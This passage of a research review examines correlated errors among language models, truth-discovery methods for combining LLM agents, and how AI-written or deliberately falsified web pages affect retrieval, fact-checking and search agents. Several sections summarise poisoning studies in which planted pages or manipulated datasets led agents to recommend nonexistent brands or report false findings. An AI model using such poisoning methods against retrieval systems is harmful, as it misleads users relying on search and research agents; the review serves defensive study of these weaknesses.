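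Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared models' forecasts directly with one another on 113 questions, so the outcomes could not create a correlation. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination of models reduced accuracy the most, though it was only the third most accurate model.

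Recent multiple-choice results look at least as bad as the older ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Wrong answers scatter more when models have to write their own. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested four models from different companies and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 14.3% of questions with ten options, on 0.4% of the 500 problems in a mathematics test called MATH-500, and on none of 60 competition problems. Liu explains the difference by separating two quantities. For M models,

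chance that all give the same wrong answer = (chance that all are wrong) × s^M,

where s is the chance that a model that errs makes the popular mistake. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.6, they share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, of questions. If s is 0.95, the figure is 16%.

Wrong answers to open-ended questions sometimes match, though. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that on 53% of the mathematics questions where several models erred, they gave the same wrong answer. This is compatible with Liu's low rates, because several models seldom fail on the same mathematics question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a chance-corrected agreement score of up to 0.35. So models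 can agree even when there is no correct answer. The same tendency might lead unconnected chatbots to invent similar references.

### Truth discovery with 13 agents

Berti-Equille tested truth-discovery methods with language models as the sources. The 13 sources were agents built on only five base models, all small enough to run locally. Some agents answered directly, while others took on a persona such as "expert" or "skeptic", took the majority answer from five attempts, or read retrieved passages first. The table gives the agents' accuracy on 160 questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic and professional subjects.

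| Base model | Agents | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 0.43–0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.63 |
| Phi 3.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 1 | 0.61 |

The largest dependence group was therefore also the least accurate, which is the case where discounting should help most.

Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, adds up votes much like the Bayesian model of Dong and colleagues, but the agents in each dependence group share about one vote. Suppose that the Llama agents all answer A, the Qwen agents and Mistral answer B, Phi answers C, and Gemma answers D. If each agent had one full vote, A would beat B by six votes to five. Under BP-TD's weights, with equal starting accuracies for all agents, B wins by two votes to one.

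BP-TD can group agents by their known base model or by how often they agree. On MMLU, an agreement threshold fixed in advance recovered the five base-model groups exactly. After grouping the agents, BP-TD repeatedly re-estimates the answers and each agent's accuracy, as other truth-discovery methods do.

Berti-Equille also used TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions, and two sets of school science questions, SciQ and ARC. The scores are averages over 40 random splits of each test into halves, with one half reserved for grading.

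| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.624 | 0.969 | 0.650 | 0.847 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.500 | 0.969 | 0.551 | 0.840 |
| TruthFinder | 0.525 | 0.969 | 0.554 | 0.858 |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.879 |
| BP-TD, grouped by agreement | 0.716 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.832 |
| Best agent, chosen with labels | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.905 |

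The weights produced a statistically significant gain over majority voting only on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, they lowered the average score, though not significantly.

Dawid-Skene failed on MMLU because it rated the Llama agents as reliable. Its answers matched the most common Llama answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. The same program worked well on 13 simulated agents that erred independently, scoring 0.992 against 0.978 for majority voting, so dependence between the agents' errors caused the failure. But the size of the failure reflects this particular set of agents, since with Kohli's nine separate models, Dawid-Skene scored 0.707 on the main task, only slightly below majority voting at 0.720.

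Methods that learn from patterns of agreement do not automatically solve the problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two that need no labels and reported that both beat majority voting. The paper's main theory assumes conditional independence, but it also extends the theory to dependent models. Berti-Equille reimplemented both methods for the 13 agents. On MMLU they scored 0.639 and 0.587, neither significantly better than majority voting, and on TruthfulQA both did significantly worse than majority voting.

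Almost all of BP-TD's gain came from the weights. A single vote weighted by base model scored 0.717 on MMLU, and 11 rounds of re-estimating accuracy left the score at 0.716. Without the weights, re-estimation lowered the score from 0.624 to 0.513, because each round gave more credit to the Llama agents. So jointly estimating answers and reliability, which makes the method truth discovery, did not improve the answers here.

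BP-TD did produce a useful ranking of the agents. Its reliability scores had a rank correlation of +0.94 with the agents' true accuracies, where +1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a perfectly reversed one. Dawid-Skene's had a correlation of −0.62. BP-TD's result is less impressive than it would be for 13 unrelated sources, because a method can achieve most of that correlation by ranking the Qwen group first and the Llama group last. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, the scores varied too much between splits to give a dependable ranking.

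The gain on MMLU was also smaller in a larger test of 10,000 questions. Majority voting scored 0.674 and BP-TD grouped by base model scored 0.707, a difference of about 320 correct answers. The ranking correlation fell to 0.68, perhaps because the agents were closer in accuracy.

### Adding a group of wrong agents

Berti-Equille tested the effect of a wrong majority by adding simulated agents to the ARC data. On each question, all the added agents gave the same wrong answer. Once they formed a majority, the accuracy of plain voting collapsed.

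| How BP-TD set the weights | Approximate accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|
| Known base model, shared by the added agents | 0.86 |
| Raw agreement, with the added agents' origin hidden | 0.72 |
| Shared errors | 0.46 |

Weights based on shared errors failed because of the same circularity as copy detection. The program took the majority's answers as true, so the wrong agents kept their full votes. Weights based on the base model gave the whole group one vote, however many agents joined it. But they require agents to report their base models honestly, since agents that each claimed a different one would each get a full vote.

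Raw agreement requires neither provenance nor an estimate of the truth, but it cannot distinguish agents that share a fault from agents that are all usually right. ARC is easy enough that good agents often agree, which may explain why raw agreement scored lower than the base-model weights. The added agents agreed with each other on every question, which made them as easy as possible to detect.

### When the largest group is right

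Discounting related agents reduces accuracy when the largest group is also the most accurate. Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best Qwen agent to the original 13 agents. Majority voting's accuracy on MMLU rose from 0.612 to 0.808 because the copies were usually right. BP-TD, with agents grouped by base model, stayed at about 0.71 because it counted all the Qwen agents as one vote.

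Berti-Equille then compared BP-TD with majority voting on 713 smaller sets of agents for each benchmark, some chosen at random and others built to make the Qwen group the largest. The table covers the random sets, and it groups agents by base model.

| Benchmark | Largest group | Share of sets where BP-TD did better | Share where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Not the most accurate | 98% | – |
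| MMLU | Most accurate | – | 84% |
| ARC | Not the most accurate | 87% | – |
| ARC | Most accurate | – | 77% |

On MMLU, the median gain in the favourable case was 10 percentage points, and the median loss in the unfavourable case was 3. In the sets built around Qwen, the median loss was 5 points. On TruthfulQA, BP-TD did worse in most sets of either kind, so knowing whether the largest group is weak is not always enough to predict the result.

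A user without labels cannot easily tell whether discounting will help or harm. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that need no labels: how often the largest group's usual answer matched that of the other agents, and how many of the majority's answers BP-TD changed. Over all 2,852 sets from the four benchmarks, they scored 0.53 and 0.51 at separating helpful cases from harmful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The average level of agreement doesn't help either, because it was almost the same on MMLU, where discounting helped, as on TruthfulQA, where it did not.

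Hossain and colleagues tried a more elaborate approach, training a program to recognise patterns of shared error from 35 statistics of the votes and choose a suitable rule for filtering the decisions. It identified the pattern correctly 85% of the time when each batch contained only one, but its choices were not clearly better than always using the same rule. In the largest test, more than half of its shortfall came from cases where it recognised the pattern but chose the wrong rule.

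These failures are unsurprising, because the same set of answers can arise whichever group is right. They do not rule out a label-free test that works, but such a test would need some further regularity, such as accurate models tending to disagree with others in a recognisable way, and these studies found no dependable one.

### What 20 labelled questions can do

Using a small set of labelled questions to choose one agent often worked better than combining the agents' answers. With 20 labelled MMLU questions, picking the agent with the most correct answers gave an average accuracy of 0.805, compared with 0.711 for BP-TD grouped by base model. Picking an agent this way also beat every method of combining answers on ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, five labels were enough to beat BP-TD. On SciQ, where nearly every agent was right, it made little difference.

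A few labels are enough because the agents differ widely in accuracy. A Qwen agent should get about 16 of 20 MMLU questions right, and a Llama agent about 9. Finding the best of several similarly accurate agents would take far more labels, though choosing the wrong one would then make little difference.

Other uses of the same labels worked badly. Berti-Equille held the answers to up to 20% of the MMLU questions fixed at the correct ones and let BP-TD estimate the rest, which changed its accuracy on the remaining questions by at most 0.001. Each label adds only one observation to an agent's record, and the program's own estimates for the other questions outweigh it. Using ten labels to choose the agreement threshold gave an accuracy of 0.669, compared with 0.713 for setting it automatically without labels. This kind of tuning needed about 40 labels before it helped.

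Kohli's results also favour choosing one good model. The best of the nine models beat the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points on one of the additional tasks and by 2.5 on another, and roughly tied with it on the main task. But Kohli identified the best model from the same answers used to grade it, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Weighting all nine by their measured accuracy barely improved on an equal vote, because the weights did not correct the errors the models shared.

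### From agents to web pages

The mechanism should carry over to the web. If many pages come from one weak model, a method that rewards agreement will overrate them. Discounting those pages will then improve accuracy, though it will reduce accuracy if the model is unusually good. Berti-Equille's figures for the size of these effects are much less transferable, because they depend on six agents sharing a model that was right less than half the time.

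The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that the remaining mistakes overlap more. Unanimous answers are therefore more accurate overall, but they still aren't good evidence in the cases where one model is wrong.

Multiple choice probably exaggerates agreement on some claims, since a date or a surname has many more possible wrong values than an exam question has options. Popular misconceptions may more closely resemble TruthfulQA questions, where models with different origins can all choose the same wrong answer. Multiple choice also forces every agent to choose one of a few listed answers. Web pages can leave a question unanswered, give a vague answer or combine two claims, so a program has to interpret their text before comparing them.

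Grouping pages would be harder than grouping agents. Berti-Equille knew which model each agent used, while most web pages do not identify the model that helped write them, and many combine a model's draft with a person's corrections. On MMLU, the agents could be grouped by how often they agreed instead, because they had answered the same 160 questions. If the true agreement rate is two thirds, the measured rate typically differs from it by chance by about 4 percentage points over 160 questions, but by about 21 points over five. Two pages retrieved for a single claim may answer even fewer of the same questions.

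Choosing the best source would not be enough on the web either, because no website covers every claim that a verifier must check, whereas the best Qwen agent could answer every question in the test. A verifier would need enough labelled questions to judge how reliable each site, or group of sites, is on each subject. However, the web also has sources that these experiments lack, such as official records and original reporting, which can supply the right answer even when every language model gets it wrong.

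The verifier's own language model can make the same mistakes as its sources, so its agreement with them may not be independent evidence. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect may be weaker when a verifier reads retrieved pages, since they could contain evidence that corrects its mistakes. But if a similar model wrote the pages, they may repeat a mistake and seem to confirm it.

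## Experiments that add AI text to the retrieved documents

Several research groups have added AI-written pages to the documents that a language model searches and measured what changed. Unlike readers of ordinary search results, they know which pages are AI-written and where the text came from.

### Adding up to 20 synthetic pages per question

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with human-checked answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten pages into one text designed to rank well in search. Content farms, which mass-produce cheap pages to attract search traffic, could easily work this way.

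Yu and colleagues added the articles one at a time. After each addition, a ranking program chose the top ten pages from the pool, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from those ten, citing the pages it used. The ranking program was either BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the query words it contains, or GPT-5-nano itself.

| Synthetic pages added | Share of pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Answers correct, BM25 | Share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Answers correct, GPT-5-nano |
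|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

By the end, synthetic pages made up two thirds of the pool, about four fifths of the top ten results and more than four fifths of the citations, but the accuracy of the answers had hardly changed.

The synthetic pages did no harm on average because they were correct more often than the pages they displaced. Another model, GPT-5-mini, compared every page with the reference answer and judged 52% of the original pages and 67% of the synthetic ones to be correct. If a page's rank was unrelated to its correctness, the share of correct pages in the top ten rose from 52% to about 64%.

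The figure of 67% is also close to 68%, the accuracy of GPT-5-nano's answers from the original pages alone, probably because writing a synthetic page is almost the same task as answering the question. To write each page, the model read several originals and settled on one account of them. When it later read eight of these pages instead of eight originals, it mostly reached the conclusions it had already written into them. This would explain why the answers barely improved even though a much larger share of the pages was correct.

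Yu and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in source diversity, but they measured the share of synthetic pages, which is not quite the same thing. A synthetic article that combines five originals may contain more of the evidence than any single original does. But however many synthetic articles the researchers added, all the information about a question still came from the same ten web pages and GPT-5-nano's memory. Some of those ten pages may also have been written by AI.

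### Adding deliberately false pages

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added pages containing deliberate errors. These pages made up less than 0.1% of the top ten when GPT-5-nano ranked the results. With BM25, they made up as much as 24% but received at most 0.5% of the citations. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of harm. The drop may be partly chance, because accuracy with GPT-5-nano varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though almost none of the false pages made the top ten.

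These results do not show that language models can recognise false pages. GPT-5-nano did not base the false pages on the original search results, so they may have ranked low because they were less relevant. GPT-5-mini also judged 38% of them correct, so many of the pages were not wrong about the question asked.

All the accuracy figures rely on grading by GPT-5-mini, which belongs to the same family as the model that wrote, ranked and read the pages. Comparing each answer with a human reference reduces the risk of shared errors, but Yu and colleagues report no human check of the grades.

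### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report that some search systems rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite every document in a collection of scientific abstracts and a collection of Wikipedia passages. They and their colleagues then compared 50 pairs of originals and rewrites from each collection, without knowing which version was AI-written, and judged the two versions equally relevant in all but one pair.

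Dai and colleagues put the human and AI versions of the documents in the same pool and searched it. The table shows how often each version of a relevant document was the top result for queries about the scientific abstracts.

| Search method | Human version first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% |
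| BM25, then re-ranked by monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% |

ANCE, TAS-B and Contriever are neural retrievers, which convert queries and documents into lists of numbers and can match them by meaning even when they share few words. Many search systems use a fast method to find results and then a slower model to reorder them. Here, BM25 tended to rank human text above AI text, but AI text tended to rank higher after the second stage.

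BM25's preference also depends on the text. It disappeared when ChatGPT rewrote the text. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, BM25 favoured the synthetic pages, presumably because GPT-5-nano was told to include distinctive keywords from the original results. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching methods vary in whether they rank human or AI-generated text higher.

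Researchers first attributed the neural retrievers' bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-written text usually has low perplexity. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, had a model rewrite documents with varying amounts of randomness and found that the more predictable versions got higher relevance scores. They concluded that the bias is inherent in retrievers built on language models. But their estimate of the effect was statistically significant in only 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset.

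Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original finding but noticed that all the neural retrievers in the original study had been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people have marked the passages that answer each query. Before this training, Contriever ranked the human version of a scientific abstract first 27.7% of the time and the AI version first 22.7% of the time. After it, the human version came first 24.0% of the time and the AI version 31.0%.

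*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern with 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, while the results for the other eight were mixed. Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent than the rest, and AI text tends to be more fluent than human text. A retriever that learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance will therefore also favour AI text. Perplexity correlated only very weakly with the relevance scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so it can be only a small part of what the retrievers learn.

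The bias therefore comes largely from training, and Huang and colleagues could reduce it by balancing the training examples. Only the companies that run commercial search engines know how they train their ranking systems, so we cannot infer from these results how strongly those systems favour AI text. But even a modest bias matters to a verifier that reads ten results, because each rewrite may displace a page with a different origin.

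After retrieval, a model has to decide which pages to rely on. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, review conflicting evidence on whether models favor AI-written text. One earlier study found that they do, even when the text is wrong, while another found that the preference disappears on factual questions. Ross and colleagues gave four models 14 versions of the same retrieved documents, some of them rewritten by language models. Accuracy depended mainly on whether a version still contained the answer. But each trial used only one kind of version, so the experiment could not show which kind a model would rely on if they conflicted.

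*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models can favour documents labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-generated.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when a model answers from pages it wrote itself. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm, and most of their 1,019 questions ask for the kind of comparison that marketers want to influence, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The rest ask for advice on topics such as personal branding. They left out factual questions, whose answers should all be the same anyway, so the study measures how much diversity the answers lose, not how often they are wrong.

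Each simulation began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model answered the question ten times from these pages, and its answers usually varied. Druck and Smith then had it expand one or more of the answers into articles, added the articles to the pages, and had it answer ten more times. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds. They counted a comparison question as converged when all ten answers named the same set of items, and an advice question as converged when a judging model found that every pair of answers it sampled had the same meaning.

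Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 ended in convergence, or 79.6%. The table shows the results for the versions of GPT-5.2.

| How the model's articles entered the evidence | Type and number of questions | Converged at start | Converged at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced every page each round | Comparison, 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replaced one page each round | Comparison, 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Joined a pool that the model searched | Comparison, 101 | 2% | 77% |
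| Joined a pool that the model searched | Comparison, 742 | 7% | 74% |
| Joined a pool that the model searched | Advice, 102 | 8% | 83% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also converged on most questions. When the model's articles replaced one page per round, 23% of comparison questions had converged after the first replacement, almost as many as the 29% when they replaced every page at once. Without the model's own articles, the answers varied only as much as they normally do.

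Chance helped decide which answer the model converged on. Nine simulations of the Twitch question ended with different lists of streamers. Even items that appeared in all ten of the first answers were missing at the end 7% to 10% of the time. Someone who asked the question ten times in the last round would get nearly identical answers and might take that as a sign of confidence, although the model had received no new information about streamers.

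The model also cited its own articles at a far higher rate than other pages. In the first round that included one of its articles, the citation rate was 38.9% for its own articles, 9.4% for other pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7.4% for those it classed as human-written. Part of the gap arose because the model's articles answered the question more directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rate was still 38.2% for the model's articles and 13.3% for other pages.

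Druck and Smith suggest that the model prefers its own work. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the article's style from the effect of its answer, which is the one the model would have given anyway. They also did not test whether one model over-cites another's articles. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a model prefers its own style. It found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in the results of an earlier study of "AI–AI bias", the tendency of models to favour text by any model.

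Whatever the cause, the weight is misplaced, because an article that only summarises the other pages adds nothing for a model that already has those pages. In the same way, the opinion of Barnett's student, who adopts the majority view of three friends, adds nothing for someone who has already heard from all three.

The simulations make this process look faster than it would be on the real web, because nobody else publishes anything while the model's articles accumulate. In two of the three designs, Druck and Smith also put the articles directly into the evidence, so the articles did not have to rank high enough in the search results to be retrieved.

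### Fact-checkers with damaged evidence

Druck and Smith avoided questions with a right answer, but other researchers have tested how false evidence affects fact-checking models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, along with the fact-checkers' articles, minus any sentences that stated or implied the verdict. The table gives the share of false English claims that one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly labelled as refuted.

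| Condition of the article | False claims labelled as refuted |
|---|---|
| Intact | 80% |
| Some of the most relevant sentences removed | 56% |
| Details changed in some of the most relevant sentences | 22% |
| Details changed in more of them | 17% |

So false evidence reduced accuracy much more than missing evidence did. But these figures do not show how often the model believed a false claim, because Shah counted every verdict except "refuted" as wrong, including "not enough evidence", which is a sensible response to an article that no longer refutes the claim. The model also saw only one article per claim, so it could not compare sources.

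Two stronger models graded the fact-checking model's reasoning, and the grades fell more slowly than its accuracy. The graders were instructed to assess how well the model used its evidence, without checking the claim independently, so a model that reasons carefully from a false article can still get good grades.

A fact-checking system's verdicts can stay stable even when the evidence it retrieves changes. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) examined a system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article and then searches for documents like it. Biasing the imaginary article changed about half of the documents retrieved but had little effect on the final verdicts.

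False evidence can also make wrong answers sound more certain. In the experiment where Yigit-Sert gave GPT-4o three passages per question, each wrong answer was scored from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). The average was 1.6 points higher when all three passages were false than when all three came from Wikipedia. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers based on Wikipedia must have averaged 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. That hedging might have warned a reader, and it was mostly missing when the passages were false. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) also reports that misleading evidence can sway language models when the evidence is hard to disprove.

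### Search agents and research agents

Deep-search agents run many searches and open pages before they answer, so they have more chances to check a claim. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 120 shopping questions. The agents searched about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones promoting nonexistent brands. Three versions of the planted pages made the same false claims with increasing apparent support. The table shows the average share of runs in which an agent recommended a nonexistent brand after seeing a planted page.

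| Apparent support for the claims | Standard instructions | Instructions to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 43% | 29% |
| More | 48% | 36% |
| Most | 51% | 39% |

Agents found independent evidence about the brand in about 2% of runs, and the cautious instructions raised this share to about 17%. The share was the same for all three versions, so less checking does not explain why the agents failed more often on the best-supported claims. A separate judging model, which was not told which pages were planted, rated how useful the answers were. For all ten agents, its average ratings were higher when the planted pages were present, so the ratings would not have revealed a problem. The reason for the higher ratings is unclear.

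The agents were much worse at resisting false pages than GPT-5-nano was in Yu and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the questions in that experiment had established answers, so other pages often contradicted the false ones. Honest pages don't contradict claims about a brand that nobody has heard of, just as hardly any page states that the article falsely attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva does not exist.

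However, contradicting evidence does not always help. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) had three AI agents research five topics, such as the safety of driverless cars, with both a genuine dataset and a manipulated version of it available. The agents retrieved the manipulated data in 84% of 450 runs. They reported its false finding without any caveat in 50% of runs, ranging from 31% for Codex to 62% for Gemini CLI, and flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Some agents that found both versions questioned the methods behind the genuine one.

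Gyevnár and colleagues then had the agents audit each dataset's provenance, for example by looking for papers that refer to it and comparing it with related data. Uncritical acceptance fell to zero and the detection rate rose to 77%, although the agents still used the manipulated data in 40% of runs. The best predictors of a high-risk rating for the manipulated data were inconsistencies with related datasets and simple statistical anomalies, which come from examining the data rather than counting the sources that appear to support it.

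### How accuracy can stay the same while independence falls

Accuracy is an average over many questions, while independence concerns whether sources make the same mistakes on the same question, so one can change without the other. Suppose the usual account of an event is wrong, but each original web page independently has a 30% chance of giving the right one. If the top ten results are all original pages, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. In the last round of Yu and colleagues' main experiment, the top ten held about two original pages and eight synthetic ones. If the synthetic pages all repeat the usual account, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

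A verifier that follows the majority will usually get this question wrong in both cases, so its accuracy barely changes. But with ten original pages, it almost always has a dissenting page that could prompt it to search further or answer "not enough information". With eight synthetic pages, it has a dissenting page only about half the time.

A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would miss this loss. To detect it, researchers would have to record where each page got its claims and count the separate origins behind the top results. They would also need labelled questions to measure how often the pages are wrong together, and how accurate and confident the verifier is when the pages' shared origin is wrong. Yu and colleagues were well placed to do some of this because they controlled which originals went into each synthetic page.

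Researchers could also test directly whether a verifier counts agreeing pages or the independent sources behind them. They could add eight agreeing pages from independent sources in one condition and eight rewrites of a single source in the other, with every page equally likely to be right. If the verifier is about equally confident in both conditions, it is counting pages.

None of these experiments made that comparison. Bi and colleagues came closest, since one of their judging models scored whether an answer rested on independent evidence. But that model received only the question, the retrieved evidence and the answer, so it had to infer independence from the text. Pages with a hidden common origin could therefore mislead it just as they could mislead the agents.

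## Tests of systems that weight documents by source reliability

Systems that answer from retrieved documents usually rank the documents by how well they match the question, regardless of who published them. Several research groups have built systems that also weight documents by estimated reliability. The estimates come from agreement between sources, fixed judgments about types of sources, relations between documents, or what a language model learned in training.

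### Agreement between sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, brought truth discovery into retrieval with a system called RA-RAG. It searches each source separately and has a language model answer the question from that source's documents alone. A filter replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the documents don't support it, and another program groups answers that mean the same thing. The sources then vote, with weights that the system has estimated beforehand from questions without known answers:

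1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, accept the answer with the largest total weight.
3. For each source, calculate r, the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out the questions it did not answer.
4. Set the source's weight to N × r − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights settle.

With nine sources, a source that matches the accepted answers 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches 10% of the time gets −0.1. To save computation, RA-RAG consults only the four most reliable sources that have something relevant. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the text processed by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

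Hwang and colleagues tested the system on artificial sources. The hardest test used nine, each covering 60% of the questions. Reliable sources answered correctly 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with Llama 3 8B as the language model.

| Unreliable sources (of 9) | Ordinary retrieval | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote, true reliabilities known |
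|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Even with seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG did as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities, because the unreliable sources seldom agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues generated each source independently, and a source that was wrong about a question gave one of nine wrong answers at random. On an average question, the seven unreliable sources cast 7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 3.8 votes for wrong answers, but each wrong answer got only about 0.4 of them. The right answer got 1.5 votes, mostly from the two reliable sources.

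If the seven sources had taken their wrong answers from one language model, the same wrong answer would get 3.8 votes against 1.5. The program would accept that answer on most questions, then give the seven sources high weights and the two reliable ones low weights. Real language models fall between these extremes. When two of Hwang and colleagues' sources are both wrong, they give the same answer 11% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that real models did so 42% of the time, on questions that mostly had nine wrong options.

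Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. They turned each claim into a yes/no question and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from 20 Google News results. For the correct answers, they used PolitiFact's fact-checking verdicts on the politicians' claims and their own checks of the X posts. The last column below shows how often you would be right by always giving that source's more common verdict.

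| Source | Claims that were true | Estimated share | Verdicts correct | Always guessing the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The result for Politician B is the most impressive, though Google News may have returned PolitiFact's own verdicts or articles repeating them. The X posts were recent and had less coverage, and the method did only slightly better on them than giving the same answer every time.

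To test a wider range of reliabilities, Hwang and colleagues resampled the X posts so that between 10% and 90% were true. The estimated and true shares had a correlation of 0.991, but a correlation can be high even when the estimates are wrong. A checker that is right about 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones would estimate 74% for a source that is 90% accurate and 26% for one that is 10% accurate, yet the correlation would be 1.

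### Fixed weights for kinds of source

A simpler approach is to decide in advance how much to trust each kind of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores 0.24 and ranks below a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.3, which scores 0.285.

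One test of the weights used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading medical claims. With the weights, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. Documents counted as relevant if they were on the right topic, so this increase does not show that the results became more truthful. Across the ten questions, the misleading documents took 16 of the 50 top-five places without the weights and 14 with them, but on two questions they took more places with the weights.

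The test was also easy, because every misleading document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents were harder to suppress when they were falsely labelled as coming from reputable sources. Giving AI text a low weight can also be a mistake, since Yu and colleagues' synthetic pages were correct more often than the web pages they drew on. Fixed weights don't account for copying either, since ten news sites that print the same agency story would each get a weight of 0.75.

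### Scores for individual facts

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score single facts, so that one false statement does not condemn a whole document. A language model breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein – was the first recipient in 1921 of – the Nobel Prize in Physics". A judging model then considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds, and gives the statement a credibility score from 0 to 10. In this example, Einstein and the prize are real but the relation is false. The system ranks statements by

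reliability = α × relevance to the question + (1 − α) × credibility,

where α sets the balance between the two. It then links the best statements into chains, because the test questions require combining several facts.

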